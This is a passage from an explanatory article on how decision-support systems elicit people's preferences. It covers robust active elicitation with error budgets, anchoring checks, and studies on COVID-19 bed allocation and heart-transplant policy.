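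It does bring the traveller closer to the threshold, which makes mistakes more likely if people waver over close decisions. Reusing the anchored price is also risky. Suppose the assistant asks for an exact figure after the yes-or-no question, records $211.50, and later finds a flight that saves two hours for $410. That flight costs $205 per hour saved, which is below the recorded figure, so the assistant would book it even if the traveller really values an hour at $200.

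The formula may be wrong, of course. A traveller might take $300 as a sign of what sensible people pay, or say yes to be agreeable, and either could carry them across the threshold. A designer can check for this in three ways:

- **Vary what comes first.** Half the travellers first answer a question at $150 an hour and the other half one at $350, and then everyone answers at $250. If the groups differ at $250, the earlier figure influenced them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent saying yes, the designer needs about 385 people in each group.
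- **Reverse the question.** "Would you arrive 1 hour 12 minutes later to save $300?" concerns the same two plans. Someone who says yes to both versions may just be agreeable. Someone who says no to both seems to favour whichever plan the question treats as theirs.
- **Change the amounts but not the rate.** Paying $150 to save 36 minutes also comes to $250 an hour. A different answer here isn't necessarily a mistake, because 36 minutes may be too short to be useful.

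### Allowing for mistaken answers

A break-even question works well for two plans and one unknown rate. With many options and many attributes, the system has to combine the answers to several questions, and some of those answers will be wrong. Phebe Vayanos and colleagues designed a method for this in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*. It starts with an uncertainty set containing every list of weights that the person might hold, for example all non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each answer removes part of the set, with the small allowance for error mentioned in the first section. If the answer to question k is "I prefer a to b", the remaining weights must satisfy

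u(a) − u(b) ≥ −εₖ

and the errors across all K questions share a fixed budget:

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_K ≤ Γ

The traveller in the first section preferred flight 3 to both flight 1 and flight 2. If those answers were free of error, the traveller's weight on price had to lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. An error budget of 0.05 widens this range to between about 0.4 and 0.6. The new range is twice as wide, but it includes a traveller whose true weight is 0.58 and who misjudged one close comparison.

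If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Vayanos and colleagues suggest a budget of

Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which describes areas under a bell curve. With σ at 0.1 and p at 90 percent, the budget is 0.18 for one question and 0.57 for ten. The allowance per question therefore falls from 0.18 to 0.06, because errors in ten answers are unlikely all to be large.

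The budget handles close calls better than accidental errors. If our traveller accidentally clicks on flight 1 instead of the best possible journey, which is better by 0.5, that one mistake uses up nearly all of the budget. An alternative is to limit how many answers can be wrong. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) describes a version that allows a chosen share of the comparisons to be wrong. If one answer in ten can be wrong, the system must account for 11 possibilities, because either all the answers are right or any one of them is wrong. This covers the accidental click, but it also allows the system to treat an answer as wrong when the person gave it with complete confidence. Vayanos and colleagues consider such limits too cautious for that reason.

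Neither allowance makes up for a wrong model of the person. The CPT paper constructs an example in which someone follows cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of the theory described earlier, while the system assumes expected utility. The set the system builds from their answers then excludes their true preferences. The person made no mistakes in answering, so a limit based on the usual rate of mistakes might be too small.

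### Planning for the least helpful answer

To choose a question, the system considers every available comparison. For each possible answer, it works out which weights would remain and which option has the highest guaranteed utility, meaning its utility under the least favourable of those weights. It scores the question by the lower of the guarantees that its answers would leave, and asks the question with the highest score. In symbols, it solves

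max over questions, min over answers, max over options, min over weights of u(option)

After the last answer, it recommends the option with the highest guarantee.

This is the maximin rule, and its choice depends on where each utility function has its zero. Vayanos and colleagues also provide a minimax-regret version, which leads to different questions. In one comparison, the maximin questions gave a higher guaranteed utility than the minimax-regret questions (0.84 against 0.75 on a normalised scale) but a higher maximum regret (0.58 against 0.53).

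Planning for the worst can even make questions look useless. Suppose an agency has two aims, and programme A achieves only the first while programme B achieves only the second. If the agency can fund just one programme, its choice might be worth 0 to a stakeholder who cares only about the other aim. Asking the stakeholder which programme they prefer raises the guarantee to 0.5, because the aim they favour must have at least half the weight. But if the agency can split the money equally, it can guarantee 0.5 without asking anything, and one answer doesn't raise the guarantee because the stakeholder might value the aims equally. Vayanos and colleagues prove that when options can be mixed freely in this way, no number of questions improves the guarantee under maximin. Asking would still make a stakeholder who cares only about the first aim much better off.

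In simulations with a fixed list of options, the robust method guaranteed more utility than its rivals. Guarantees were scaled so that 0 was the best possible without any questions and 1 was what full knowledge would allow. After ten questions, the lowest guarantee among the simulated people averaged 0.91, compared with 0.54 for random questions and 0.50 for the best-performing recent rival, an "ellipsoidal" method from 2019. The true rank of the recommended option is a fairer test, because the robust method is designed to maximise guaranteed utility. By that measure, the robust method was better after five questions, with an average rank of 5.7 against 7.5 for the ellipsoidal method. After ten, the ellipsoidal method was slightly ahead, at 4.0 against 4.3, though its worst recommendations still ranked lower than the robust method's.

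### A test on COVID-19 priorities

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the maximin method on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants imagined they were healthcare professionals in May 2020, helping to write guidelines on who should get a critical-care bed when there weren't enough.

The researchers created 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days spent waiting, then used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate the results of each. Participants saw two policies side by side, with 14 outcomes for each: life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The system also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which the researchers left off the screen because they were harder to interpret. Participants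 could choose either policy or say they were indifferent.

Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random, and half started with each set. Between the sets, they solved three puzzles, such as working out the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more. The puzzles were meant to distract people from their earlier answers and to expose bots. The researchers had already computed the best next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine earlier answers, so participants didn't have to wait for questions with either method.

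The system then calculated one recommended policy from each set of ten answers, and the last question asked participants which of the two they preferred. This is a good test because it doesn't require knowing a participant's true utility function, and it compares both methods on the same person.

After removing careless or repeated responses, the researchers had 193 participants out of 250 recruits. In the final comparison, 94 preferred the policy from the robust questions, 61 preferred the one from the random questions, and 38 were indifferent, some because the two policies were the same. Of the 155 participants with a strict preference, 61 percent chose the robust method's policy. Johnston and colleagues describe this as outperforming random questions by 21 percent, which is the 33-person difference divided by 155. The result was statistically significant and remained so when they removed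 more of the fastest participants.

The real advantage may be larger, because the final answer can be mistaken too. If 18 percent of those answers were wrong, as in the less stable of the kidney-allocation studies, a true share of 67 percent would produce the observed 61 percent.

Several things limit what follows from this result:

- Both recommendations used the same worst-case rule, so the experiment tested only the choice of questions. We don't know whether participants would have preferred a recommendation based on their most likely weights.
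- Random questions are an easy opponent. Johnston and colleagues chose them as the next best method in the earlier simulations, which is true of the lowest guarantee after ten questions but not of the average rank, where the ellipsoidal method did much better.
- The winning policy may not have been anyone's favourite among the 25. Finding out would have required many more comparisons.
- Participants took 6.5 minutes on average for 21 comparisons and three puzzles, or about 16 seconds per question. That isn't long to weigh 28 numbers, and some people probably looked at only one or two of them.

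Johnston and colleagues also report that 128 of the 193 people gave a sequence of answers to the robust questions that nobody else gave, and take this as evidence that preferences varied. But if everyone had picked one of the two policies at random each time, about 160 people would have had unique sequences. Repeating some questions would have helped to distinguish varied preferences from careless answers, but the study didn't repeat any.

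### Forty questions about heart transplants

A designer who expects the options to change may want to learn the weights themselves, which takes longer. For *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare results of a transplant system, such as life-years gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. The researchers wanted to know what people hoped the system would achieve, and left a computer to work out which patients should get hearts. Participants could also answer "too close to call".

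The interface translated each difference into real quantities. In one example, survival on the waiting list was 13.8 percentage points higher under option B, which the screen also showed as 692 fewer deaths a year.

Participants answered 40 questions on average, and between 17 and 74 each. People who gave up did so after about eight questions, and the results exclude them. Everyone who finished then answered ten random questions as a check. The learned weights predicted 76 percent of these answers, or 80 percent when "too close to call" replies were left out. When Zilberstein and colleagues forgave errors where the weights favoured the wrong option by no more than 0.1, accuracy rose to 91 percent.

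Is that accurate enough? They averaged everyone's weights and used them to score policies in a simulation of transplants in 2019.

| Policy | Score | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 0.308 | 66% |
| Give each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years | 0.430 | 92% |
| Policy optimised for the learned weights | 0.441 | 95% |

The "best possible" score requires knowing in advance which hearts and patients will arrive. Both alternatives beat the current policy by more than 0.1, so fairly rough weights would probably be enough to reject it. The optimised policy beats the simple life-years rule by only 0.011. If the scores are on a similar scale to those in the ten check questions, the forgiven error of 0.1 is about nine times that difference. Averaging across 26 people removes some of the error, but a designer should test whether the optimised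 policy still wins when the weights change a little. The two policies also differ in ways people may care about. For example, 66 percent of socio-economically disadvantaged patients got a transplant under the optimised policy, compared with 61 percent under the life-years rule.

Thirteen participants also explained their answers in words. Language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79 percent of the check answers, while the weights predicted 82 percent. The difference is four answers out of 130, so the explanations may not have made predictions worse, but they took time to write and there is no sign that they helped.

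An "about equal" button has almost no downside. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports simulations in which systems that learned from "undecided" answers reached a low error and a low worst-case regret much faster than systems that didn't. Real people may not use the button often enough to produce such a large benefit. Participants in the heart study chose "too close to call" on only 12 of the 260 check questions, and those in the COVID-19 study said they were indifferent on 9 percent of questions.

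### Stopping at a tolerable loss

A system needs a good reason to ask 40 questions if people start giving up after eight. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes a system that lets the user say how large a loss they would tolerate. The system asks how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, it updates its ranking and asks the user to compare the top option with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when the probability of losing more than the tolerated amount is low enough.

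Suppose the leading option is ahead of its only rival by 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, or about 10.5 percent, with a standard error of 0.10. If the error follows a bell curve, there is a 16 percent chance that the leader is actually the worse option, but only a 6.5 percent chance that it is more than 5 percent worse. A system that must be 90 percent sure of picking the better option therefore has to ask another question, but it could stop if a loss of up to 5 percent were acceptable. With several rivals, the system adds up the probabilities for each one. This overstates the risk, so the system asks slightly more questions than it needs to.

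In simulations with a 5 percent tolerance, the rule saved between 11 and 36 percent of the optional comparisons. When the rule stopped the questioning, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 9.5 percent of the time, just under the 10 percent it was designed to allow. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 questions. The system starts with 15 and may ask up to 30 more, so the rule would save roughly 3 to 11 questions.

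These figures assume that errors are random and independent. If an anchor has raised all of someone's ratios, their answers will be consistent with each other, and the system will treat a biased estimate as precise and stop early. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek had no human participants, so they couldn't test for this.

### What other checks cost

Addressing some biases requires a different kind of question, and each extra question takes time. The table assumes 16 seconds per question, a rough estimate based on the COVID-19 study. A simple flight comparison is usually quicker, and a matching question may be slower.

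| Check | Extra time per person | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a range | About 16 seconds for the second number | The person has no exact figure |
| Ask in two response modes | 16 seconds, or 32 if the answers conflict | Choices and prices imply different values |
| Match in both directions | 16 seconds | The units of the answer affect the trade-off |
| Vary the starting figure | None, but it takes hundreds of people | Anchoring |
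| Repeat the question | 16 seconds each time, ideally on another day | Random error |
| Show what the answers imply | About 16 seconds to read and confirm | Weights or prices the person doesn't accept |

Ariely and colleagues explained their anchoring results by suggesting that people know roughly what they would pay but have no exact price, and a range suits such people. If a traveller says an hour is worth between $80 and $180, the slower plan is right at every value in the range. If they say $200 to $320, choosing the slower plan could lose them up to $84 and choosing the faster one up to $60, so the break-even question may be worth asking. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate facts, and they may do the same with their own prices. The system can allow for this by widening the range, without asking another question. Doubling the width of the first range gives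 $30 to $230, which is still below the break-even value of $250.

A range doesn't protect against an anchor that moves both ends. If the starting figure has a weight of 0.23 in the answer, starting at $350 instead of $150 raises the stated price by $46. Randomising the starting figure across many travellers can reveal this effect and makes the average fairer, but each traveller's answer still has an error that depends on the figure they saw.

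Matching in both directions is more useful for one person. The assistant first asks what extra fare would make a flight one hour shorter equally good, and the traveller says $60. Later it asks how much time a flight costing $60 more would have to save. A consistent answer would be an hour. If the traveller says 40 minutes, they are valuing an hour at $90. Scale compatibility predicts a difference in this direction, since the first answer is in dollars and the second in minutes. If that is the cause, the best figure probably lies between $60 and $90, but taking the midpoint would assume that the two biases are equally strong. The assistant should keep the range and ask again only when the decision depends on which value in the range is right.

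Asking for a price as well as a choice can produce a similar range, and the assistant can then show the traveller any conflict that matters. The evidence for reconciling answers this way is mixed. When Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewers confronted 11 students with their conflicting answers, most changed one, but the interviewers pressed those who resisted. An assistant should therefore present the two answers in random order, avoid suggesting which one is wrong, and let the traveller keep both. If the traveller gives the revised answer again a week later, they probably didn't change it just to be polite.

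Repeating a question has better support, but it only reduces random error. As calculated earlier, three sessions could halve an error rate of 18 percent if the errors were independent. A question with a misleading template will get the same misleading answer each time. Repeating questions that don't affect the decision also wastes time, so the system should repeat only the break-even question, and only when the possible loss is large.

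Showing people what their answers imply is the easiest check to add, since the system has already done the calculation. It could tell the traveller, "From your answers, you would pay up to $240 to arrive 1 hour 12 minutes earlier. Is that right?" People seem to notice gaps in their answers when they see concrete cases, as they did when Li, Tamkin and colleagues asked about their reading tastes and then showed them articles. But the $240 is a new anchor, and a tired traveller may simply agree. The assistant could instead show the two plans with their prices and arrival times, mark the one it intends to book, and ask whether the traveller would prefer the other.
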